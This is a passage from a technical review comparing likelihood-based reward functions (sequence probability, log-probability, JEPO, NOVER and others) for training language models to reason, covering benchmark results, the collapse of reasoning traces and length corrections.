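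The sample is also small. If the AUC varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. The lead over the verifier on general questions is much larger than this error, but the differences in mathematics are not. Yu and colleagues also kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, since the AUC needs both. Training can include questions that every trace gets wrong. A likelihood reward still ranks the traces for those questions, and the model learns from the ranking.

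In this test, Qwen2.5 models scored responses from another released model, whereas in training a policy scores its own traces. The size of the scoring model mattered little, and even a 0.5-billion-parameter model beat the trained verifier on both sets of questions.

RLPR's reward had a much better AUC than the rule-based reward, but it led to only slightly better training results. Yu and colleagues trained models on the same general questions with each reward and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.6 with RLPR and 52.6 with the rule-based reward, and a small Gemma model scored 26.0 and 25.3. Llama-3.1-8B gained more from RLPR, scoring 42.3 compared with 38.5. However, for Llama and Gemma, the RLPR runs filtered the questions and the rule-based runs did not.

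Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which the model-based checker xVerify judges answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify but was only 0.8 points better as a training reward. A likely reason is that rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. This mostly removes a learning signal, whereas accepting wrong answers would teach the model something false, so a model can still learn from the answers the rules accept.

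### One training method for all rewards

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short final answers. NuminaProof (about 50,000 mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions with responses) have long ones.

The comparisons covered the four rewards in common use and an exact-match checker. All runs used RLOO with the same learning rate, and the likelihood rewards kept the reference-answer term. Each training step used eight questions, with 32 traces per question for short answers and four for long ones. The checker gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, so it differed from the likelihood rewards in more than how it recognized a correct answer.

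The table gives accuracy on the short-answer datasets, averaged over two runs. The first number is for greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token. The second is for sampling at temperature 1, where the model draws each token from its unmodified probabilities.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checker | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
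| Sequence probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the four likelihood rewards differ by at most 1.7 points in every column. Repeated runs with the same reward sometimes varied by about as much, so the table does not establish a ranking among them.

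There is also no clear winner between the likelihood rewards and the checker. With groups of 32 traces, both log-probability rewards fell slightly short of the checker for Qwen on DeepScaleR, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat it. In a second set of runs with groups of four, the checker beat all four likelihood rewards for Llama on MATH and for Qwen on DeepScaleR.

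### Greedy and sampled answers

The rewards differ much more under sampling. For Qwen on MATH, accuracy falls by about 3 points with sequence probability as the reward and by about 13 with log-probability.

This follows from how each reward treats uncertainty. Suppose that after a trace, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and two wrong answers 0.25 and 0.15. Greedy decoding returns the right answer, at least if each answer is a single token, but sampling returns it only 60% of the time. Training on sequence probability favors moving nearly all the probability to the most likely answer, whereas training on log-probability keeps it spread out.

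Some of the drop may also come from surface form. The evaluation required an exact match, so a sampled 1.6 counted as wrong when the reference was 8/5. A model that spreads its probability over several correct notations would score lower under sampling without making more mistakes. Grading the same samples with a checker that accepts equivalent forms would measure this effect.

Log-probability rewards give the lowest perplexity on the reference answer. For Qwen on MATH, perplexity was 1.55 with log-probability, 1.97 with the mean token probability, 5.85 with sequence probability and 8.25 with the checker. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 1.99.

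These figures are based on one trace at a time, which exaggerates the gaps. A model's overall probability of giving an answer is the average over its traces. If one trace gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the average of the two logarithms is −3.5, but the logarithm of the average probability is −0.8. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the probability over 32 traces before taking the logarithm, the gap between log-probability and sequence probability for Qwen on MATH shrank from 1.33 to 0.64 per token.

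JEPO, another reward in the comparison, uses this averaging during training. It rewards a group of traces for the logarithm of their average probability. With groups of four, JEPO beat log-probability by about 4 to 6 points when answers were sampled. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference with greedy decoding and judged the extra complexity unjustified.

### Results on long answers

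For the long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the average log-probability of the reference answer per token. Higher values, closer to zero, are better:

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | −1.184 | −1.349 | −1.397 |
| Sequence probability | −1.286 | −1.186 | −1.577 | −1.298 |
| Mean token probability | −1.116 | −1.022 | −0.951 | −0.899 |
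| Average log-probability | −1.118 | −1.024 | −0.945 | −0.893 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | −1.017 | −0.940 | −0.890 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.113 | −1.017 | −0.938 | −0.891 |

On the proofs, using sequence probability as the reward barely changed either model's performance. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better. Most, but not all, of Alpaca's answers are long, so the reward may have trained the models mainly on the short ones.

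Training with the log-probability reward performed only as well as supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning traces shrank to a few tokens during training, so there was little left to improve except the direct prediction of the answer. Without a trace, the reference-answer term for log-probability is the same as supervised fine-tuning.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting. Their evidence is strong against sequence probability but weak against mean token probability, which never trails log-probability by more than 0.012 in this table. The mean token probability also did better on short answers when the model sampled them.

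The training budget may matter too. In earlier work by Tang and colleagues, JEPO eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that those runs lasted about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

### GeneralThinker's comparison with a binary reward

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park compared a binary reward for exact matches with a reward equal to the summed log-probability of the reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 21,204 mathematical and general questions and evaluated it with greedy decoding and exact matching.

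On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the log-probability and binary rewards both averaged 31.5%. The log-probability reward scored higher on each of four general benchmarks, averaging 36.4% compared with 34.6% for the binary reward.

Their full method also adjusts the credit for each token of the reasoning. It compares the token's log-probability when the prompt includes the reference answer with its log-probability under the original model without that answer. Tokens that become relatively more probable get more credit. If $\hat A$ is the trace's advantage from the log-probability reward, token t receives

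$$\hat A_t = \hat A + \lambda\,|\hat A|\,\omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the adjustment changes a token's advantage by at most 10% and cannot change its sign.

The full method averaged 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on the general benchmarks. More than half of its 2.5-point gain over log-probability alone in mathematics and science came from AMC23, where it solved 12 of the 40 competition problems, compared with 8 for log-probability alone.

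The ablations changed how the method adjusts and limits the credit for reasoning tokens. Without limits on the adjustment, the general average fell to 34.3%. None of these runs changed how the method scores the reference answer, so they don't test corrections for its length or wording. The adjustment could even add a bias toward the reference's notation. If the prompt includes the reference answer 8/5, a trace that writes 8/5 becomes more probable than one that writes 1.6. Piao and Park acknowledge that the signal may respond to wording, formatting and clues that reveal the answer.

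The results for different values of λ suggest how much the scores vary by chance:

| λ | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (log-probability alone) | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| 0.05 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| 0.2 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.4 | 32.4 | 34.0 |

An adjustment of at most 5% lowered the general average by 1.9 points, and doubling that limit raised it by 2.5. It is hard to see why such small changes would have opposite effects of this size. Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, and it could also account for the 1.8-point advantage of log-probability over the binary reward.

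### Why the papers disagree

Yu and colleagues found token averaging essential in their ablation, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the product of token probabilities worked as well as any other reward on short answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues favor log-probability for long answers, but for Xu and colleagues, who developed DRO, the average log-probability was the weakest likelihood reward. Their experiments differ in several ways:

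| Experiment | Reference answers | Algorithm | Reference-answer term | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | About 13 tokens on average | GRPO | No | Sampled answers, graded by language models |
| MATH and DeepScaleR | Short final answers | RLOO | Yes | Greedy and sampled answers, exact match |
| NuminaProof and Alpaca | Proofs and mostly long responses | RLOO | Yes | Log-probability of the reference |
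| DRO | Averages of 6 to 1,204 tokens | GRPO | No | Sampled answers, scored by a judge model or against known answers |

Answer length explains much of the conflict over token averaging. Using the same models and algorithm, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that sequence probability worked on short answers but failed on proofs. Proofs also differ from short answers in other ways, but the formula for sequence probability predicts this failure. Yang and colleagues also describe log-probability as generally more practical for long references. RLPR's training data had no length limit, so some answers were long enough to cause the same problem.

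Length does not fully explain RLPR's result. A reward close to zero should leave a model unchanged, as it did on the proofs, but the RLPR model trained without token averaging ended about 8 points below its starting score on TheoremQA. GRPO's rescaling may explain the difference, because it can amplify the noise in tiny rewards. But RLPR's filter should have removed many of the affected questions, so this is at best a partial explanation.

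Decoding also cannot explain why RLPR's ablation and the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues disagree. Yu and colleagues sampled their Qwen models' answers at temperature 1, and RLPR's ablation found that mean token probability did better than sequence probability. Under the same kind of sampling, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that sequence probability did better by 3 to 8 points. Decoding may explain a different disagreement, over the weak results that Tang and colleagues reported for log-probability on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe those results were weak because Tang and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.

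Kwiatkowski and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues about long answers partly because the two groups measured success differently. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the reference text, which the reference-answer term trains directly. Xu and colleagues left that term out and, on two of their datasets, had a judge compare the model's own answers with those of the untrained model. A reward can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the DRO experiments, for example, supervised fine-tuning on the reference revisions worsened the model's answers, although it directly trains the model to predict that text.

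Xu and colleagues also label the average log-probability "VeriFree", which is misleading because VeriFree uses the sequence probability, RLOO and a reference-answer term, and their run used none of these. The run's poor result on long answers is evidence about the average log-probability under GRPO, and VeriFree remains untested on those datasets.

In the DRO experiments, rewarding mean token probability beat rewarding average log-probability by only 0.4 points on FinQA, where answers average six tokens, but by 4.3 to 4.8 points on the three datasets with longer answers. This fits the small differences that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found with greedy decoding on short answers. But FinQA also used a different model and task, so length may not be the only cause.

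If Xu and colleagues are right that improbable, stylistically unusual tokens weaken the average log-probability, surface form causes part of this gap. Their training runs do not isolate this cause. A direct test would be to rewrite the references in the model's own style and check whether the gap shrinks.

In the Native Reasoning Training experiments, however, the geometric mean beat the mean token probability on all three models, although the references were long. Under GRPO, the geometric mean and the average log-probability should lead to nearly the same training when a question's scores are close together. For example, average log-probabilities of −0.60, −0.55, −0.50 and −0.45 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the corresponding geometric means give −1.32, −0.47, 0.42 and 1.36. The results may differ from DRO's because DRO lacks the reference-answer term, or because of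 the training data or benchmarks. No experiment so far separates these possibilities.

Scores are also hard to compare across papers because graders and answer formats differ. Before training, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 21.2% of MATH problems, while the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *GeneralThinker* solved 48.2% of MATH-500, a sample of the same test problems. Both evaluations required exact matches, but the prompts asked for different answer formats. After training, 3-billion-parameter Qwen models scored between 56% and 60% in both papers. Much of the 35-point gain that Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured therefore probably came from learning to write answers in the expected form. Learning the format affects scores under all their rewards, including the checker, so it inflates the apparent benefit of training more than the differences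 between rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different scores in papers with different graders.

They also warn against relying on Qwen models alone. In one experiment they review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a reward identifies good reasoning. RLPR's ablations, *GeneralThinker* and most of the DRO experiments used Qwen models, and DRO's remaining runs used a model distilled into Qwen. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained Llama, and found the same near-tie under greedy decoding, losses under sampling and failure of sequence probability on proofs.

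## How the length of the reasoning enters the reward

Traces for the same question share a reference answer, but their reasoning can differ in length. If length alone makes the reference answer more or less probable, it biases the reward differently across traces, and comparing traces within the group does not remove this bias. Training can then lengthen or shorten the reasoning whether or not that improves it.

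### Shrinking traces

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a negative correlation between trace length and log-probability within questions, both on proofs and on MATH problems. On MATH, the correlation became slightly positive when they used the probability instead of its logarithm.

The training runs followed a similar pattern. On short-answer problems, rewards based on log-probability shortened the traces at first, but the length later recovered. Rewards based on probability caused no such dip. On long answers, the traces shrank quickly and stayed short. The table gives the average trace length in tokens before and after training:

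| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 327 | 222 | 474 | 226 |
| Log-probability | 299 | 381 | 9 | 5 |
| Average log-probability | 303 | 372 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean token probability | 320 | 420 | 9 | 10 |
| Sequence probability | 314 | 429 | 470 | 225 |

These counts include formatting tokens, so a response with no reasoning counts as five tokens. The traces that remained on proofs were therefore nearly empty. They also made no difference to the answer. For the Llama model trained with log-probability, averaging the reference's probability over 32 traces gave the same score as using one trace, to four decimal places.

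The sequence-probability reward preserved the reasoning traces on proofs only because it was too small for the model to learn from. On Alpaca, which includes some short answers, the same reward cut Qwen's traces from 84 tokens to 17.

The logarithm may explain the temporary dip on short answers. Suppose a short trace always gives the reference a probability of 0.05, while a long trace gives it 0.5 if the reasoning succeeds and 0.0001 if it fails.

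| | Short traces | Long traces, 50% succeed | Long traces, 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average log-probability | −3.00 | −4.95 | −1.54 |

The probability reward favors long traces throughout. The log-probability reward penalizes failures heavily, so it favors short traces until the long ones become reliable. The reference-answer term could also cause the recovery by making the reference more probable after a failed trace. If that probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, long traces would average a log-probability reward of −2.65 even with a 50% success rate.

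Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and it cannot fully explain why the traces got shorter. On proofs, the mean token probability, which involves no logarithm, shortened the traces as much as the log-probability did.

### Attempts to preserve the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies on long answers. The first was a stronger KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original output distribution. The second was a penalty for short traces:

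$$R_{\text{length}}(z) = r \cdot \min\big(|z| - \ell_0,\, 0\big).$$

Here |z| is the number of tokens in the trace, and $\ell_0$ is a threshold between 100 and 500 tokens. They set r, the penalty for each token below the threshold, to roughly offset the reward the model had gained by shortening its traces over the first 40 training steps. For example, if the reward had risen by 30 while the average length fell by 300 tokens, r would be 0.1, and a trace 100 tokens below the threshold would lose 10.

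Both penalties kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less probable. A stronger KL penalty or a higher length threshold reduced their probability further.

A length penalty encourages the model to write more, even if the added text isn't useful. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a related problem in Qwen3 models rewarded for longer reasoning. Their reasoning got longer, but the later growth tended to coincide with more repetition.

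The third remedy was a warm start. At first, the reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after a trace, perhaps because the model was not used to answering after this kind of reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore sampled traces from the original Llama model and fine-tuned it to write the reference proofs after them, without training it on the traces. They then started reinforcement learning from this model. The traces still shrank, but settled at 100 to 200 tokens. The model predicted the reference proofs about as well as one trained with supervised fine-tuning, but no better.

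The warm start made the model more familiar with traces and preserved some of the reasoning, which suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to the collapse. It also shows that longer traces do not necessarily help, since a model can learn to ignore a trace and predict the proof from the question alone.

### Possible explanations

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. One possibility is that models take longer to learn from long traces. The reward applies to the whole trace, so the more tokens it contains, the harder it is to learn which ones helped. Short traces might then do better at first and lose their advantage later, which would fit the recovery on mathematics problems. But this does not explain why only log-probability rewards cause the dip there, and if it were right, the length penalty should have helped.

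Another possibility is that the model reasons internally while it writes a long answer. A proof gives it hundreds of tokens in which to do this, while a short answer gives it almost none, so written reasoning becomes more valuable. One suggested test is to build datasets with answers of intermediate length and look for the length at which the traces stop collapsing.

Reasoning can also collapse under rewards not based on likelihood, whenever it does not improve the reward early in training. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models trained to choose labels for subjective questions. After about 70 training steps, response length fell sharply because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Forcing the models to reason gave mixed results for Qwen2.5 but consistently helped Mistral-7B.

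### Longer training with JEPO

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, had better results on proofs with JEPO. Its reward for a group of G traces is

$$R(z_1,\ldots,z_G) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(y^* \mid x, z_i)\Big).$$

A trace's advantage is this reward minus the same quantity computed without that trace. For long answers, the best trace dominates the average. If four traces give a proof log-probabilities of −110, −120, −121 and −122, JEPO gives the first an advantage of about 9.3 and each of the others about −0.29. With the plain log-probability as the reward, RLOO would give them advantages of 11, −2.3, −3.7 and −5.

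JEPO therefore penalizes failed traces only lightly, which should favor long traces if their quality varies more. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the effect was small. After training on proofs, traces averaged 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen with JEPO, compared with 9 and 5 with log-probability.

Tang and colleagues warn against dividing the log-probabilities by the answer's length before averaging over traces, and report that JEPO works poorly on proofs when this is done. If the proof in the example has 100 tokens, the four log-probabilities become −1.10, −1.20, −1.21 and −1.22 after the division. The best trace then contributes only slightly more to the average than each of the others.

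They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a set of about 58,000 proofs, holding some out for testing. At both sizes, JEPO predicted the held-out proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and its final performance was also better. This supports Kwiatkowski and colleagues' explanation of the earlier result. However, JEPO uses more computation per pass because it also generates four traces for every question.

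Besides training for longer than Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used 64 or 128 questions per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. They also used larger models, a weak KL penalty, and a penalty for badly formatted responses. Any of these differences could have helped.

JEPO needed direct training on the reference proofs to work well. When Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of the reference-answer term from about 1 to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model improved much more slowly. Without the term, performance leveled off at a worse value. They suggest that reasoning traces for proofs are usually high-level outlines, so the model still has to learn to write the full proof. On MATH, by contrast, small weights worked better, perhaps because a large weight encouraged the model to memorize answers regardless of the reasoning.

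Supervised fine-tuning also trains directly on the proofs, so JEPO's advantage must come from something else. The traces may contain useful reasoning, or seeing each proof after several different traces may simply reduce overfitting, as varied training examples do. Tang and colleagues note that the changing traces add diversity to training, but they do not report trace lengths or separate the two effects. Replacing each trace with one written for another question would help distinguish them.

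### The near-zero correlation in RLPR

Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between response length and RLPR's reward, the mean token probability. For each question, they sampled eight responses and computed the Spearman rank correlation between length and reward. The correlation averaged −0.060 and was statistically significant for only 8% of questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

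This result is compatible with the negative correlations that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found, because Yu and colleagues used probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and their reference answers were mostly much shorter than proofs. They also sampled responses from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that reinforcement learning had already taught to reason, so it may not have had the initial difficulty with traces that Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed.

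The statistical test is also weak. With eight responses, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, so the test would usually miss a moderate effect in any one question. The average is more informative. If it covers the 100 questions that people marked for the reward-quality test, its standard error is about 0.04, which rules out a strong average correlation but not a weak negative one. Positive and negative correlations in different questions could also cancel in the average.

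Both groups trained Qwen models with this type of reward on short answers, and the traces grew. RLPR's responses became steadily longer during training, and Qwen's traces nearly doubled in length on MATH. The evidence against a length effect does not extend to proofs, where rewarding the mean token probability led to nearly empty traces.

### NOVER's correction for trace length

*NOVER* builds a correction for trace length into its reward. The method computes the reference answer's perplexity after each trace, where lower is better, but first divides the average negative log-probability by a factor that grows with the trace:

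$$P(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n\,N(|z|)}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})\right), \qquad N(|z|) = \max\big(1,\, 1+\log|z|\big).$$

The paper's stated purpose is to reduce the length bias of perplexity. The formula does so by favoring longer traces. Suppose that the average negative log-probability is 1.0 after each of three traces. With natural logarithms (the paper does not specify the base), the perplexities are:

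| Trace length | N | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.30 | 1.35 |
| 100 tokens | 5.61 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 tokens | 7.91 | 1.13 |

The three traces predict the answer equally well, and without the correction all three perplexities would be 2.72. With the correction, the longest trace gets the best score. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding of the paper. The 1,000-token trace scores better than the 100-token trace as long as its average negative log-probability is less than 1.41 times that of the 100-token trace.

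The bias toward longer reasoning can outweigh differences in quality. In a medical example from *NOVER*, the better of two responses had a perplexity of 1.406 and the worse one 1.516. If the worse response's reasoning trace had 300 tokens, extending it to 1,400 without making the answer more probable would lower its perplexity to 1.403.

Whether the correction helps depends on the existing bias. If longer traces lower the answer's log-probability for reasons unrelated to quality, as they may early in training, a length bonus counteracts this. If length has almost no effect, as in RLPR's test, the correction introduces a new bias. The formula applies the same factor in both cases and at every stage of training.

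### Ranks and the efficiency reward

NOVER ranks the correctly formatted responses to each question by perplexity and bases the reward on the rank, because gains in perplexity varied so much between samples that using perplexity directly made training unstable. For tasks with objectively correct answers, the best response gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, the reward falls in equal steps, so four responses get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

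Ranking removes any distortion that leaves the order of the traces unchanged, which is another reason why NOVER doesn't need a no-reasoning baseline. The length correction can change the order, so its effect remains after ranking. Ranking also ignores the size of the differences, so perplexities of 1.2000 and 1.2001 receive different ranks. When traces are nearly tied, their lengths can therefore determine which one ranks higher.

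A separate efficiency reward favors short traces. It is the fraction of the other responses that a response beats on both perplexity and trace length. The following example uses the graded ranks for open-ended tasks:

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 300 | 50 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity after the length correction | 1.093 | 1.079 | 1.127 | 1.226 |
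| Rank reward | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Efficiency reward | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.08 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trace A makes the answer most probable, but the length correction puts trace B first. The efficiency reward puts A back in first place because A is shorter than C and has better perplexity. D is the shortest trace but gets no efficiency reward because its perplexity is the worst. The two parts of the method therefore counteract each other. Without the length correction, A would also beat B on both length and perplexity, and its efficiency reward would be 0.67.

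A well-formatted response gets an additional reward of 1, while a badly formatted one gets a total reward of 0, so a low perplexity cannot make up for broken formatting.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, a reward for shorter reasoning initially shortened a Qwen3-4B model's responses without making them less accurate. Later in training, the average length rose again, mainly because incorrect responses grew longer. The NOVER reward offers some protection against this because a short trace benefits only if it also has a lower perplexity.

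*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* rewards correct final answers and penalizes the trace's total length. It divides the penalty among the steps according to how much each one raises the reference answer's average log-probability. This can discourage padding in a useful trace without penalizing every step equally.

### Ablations of the NOVER reward

The ablations in *NOVER* track response length during training. With only the format and rank rewards, training could fail. In some cases the responses became extremely long and garbled and lost their required format, while in others the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's subject.

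The paper attributes both failures to a mismatch between the model being trained and the proxy, an older copy of the model that computes the perplexities. Synchronization reduces this mismatch by moving the proxy a tenth of the way toward the current model every 100 steps. This made training much more stable, although response length still occasionally exploded.

Another version added the efficiency reward and withheld all rewards from badly formatted responses. The model could then partly recover from failures, but they kept recurring. Only the full method, which also includes synchronization, was stable. The paper reports more than 200,000 training steps without either failure.

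Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed their rewards with the current model, so a mismatched proxy probably does not explain the collapse they observed. Their runs also included a reference-answer term, which NOVER lacks, so the model could keep improving its predictions after it stopped reasoning.

The ablations do not isolate the effect of the efficiency reward, because it was introduced together with the stricter format rule. None of them removes the length correction, so it is unclear whether the correction prevents the reasoning from collapsing or contributes to the explosions in length.
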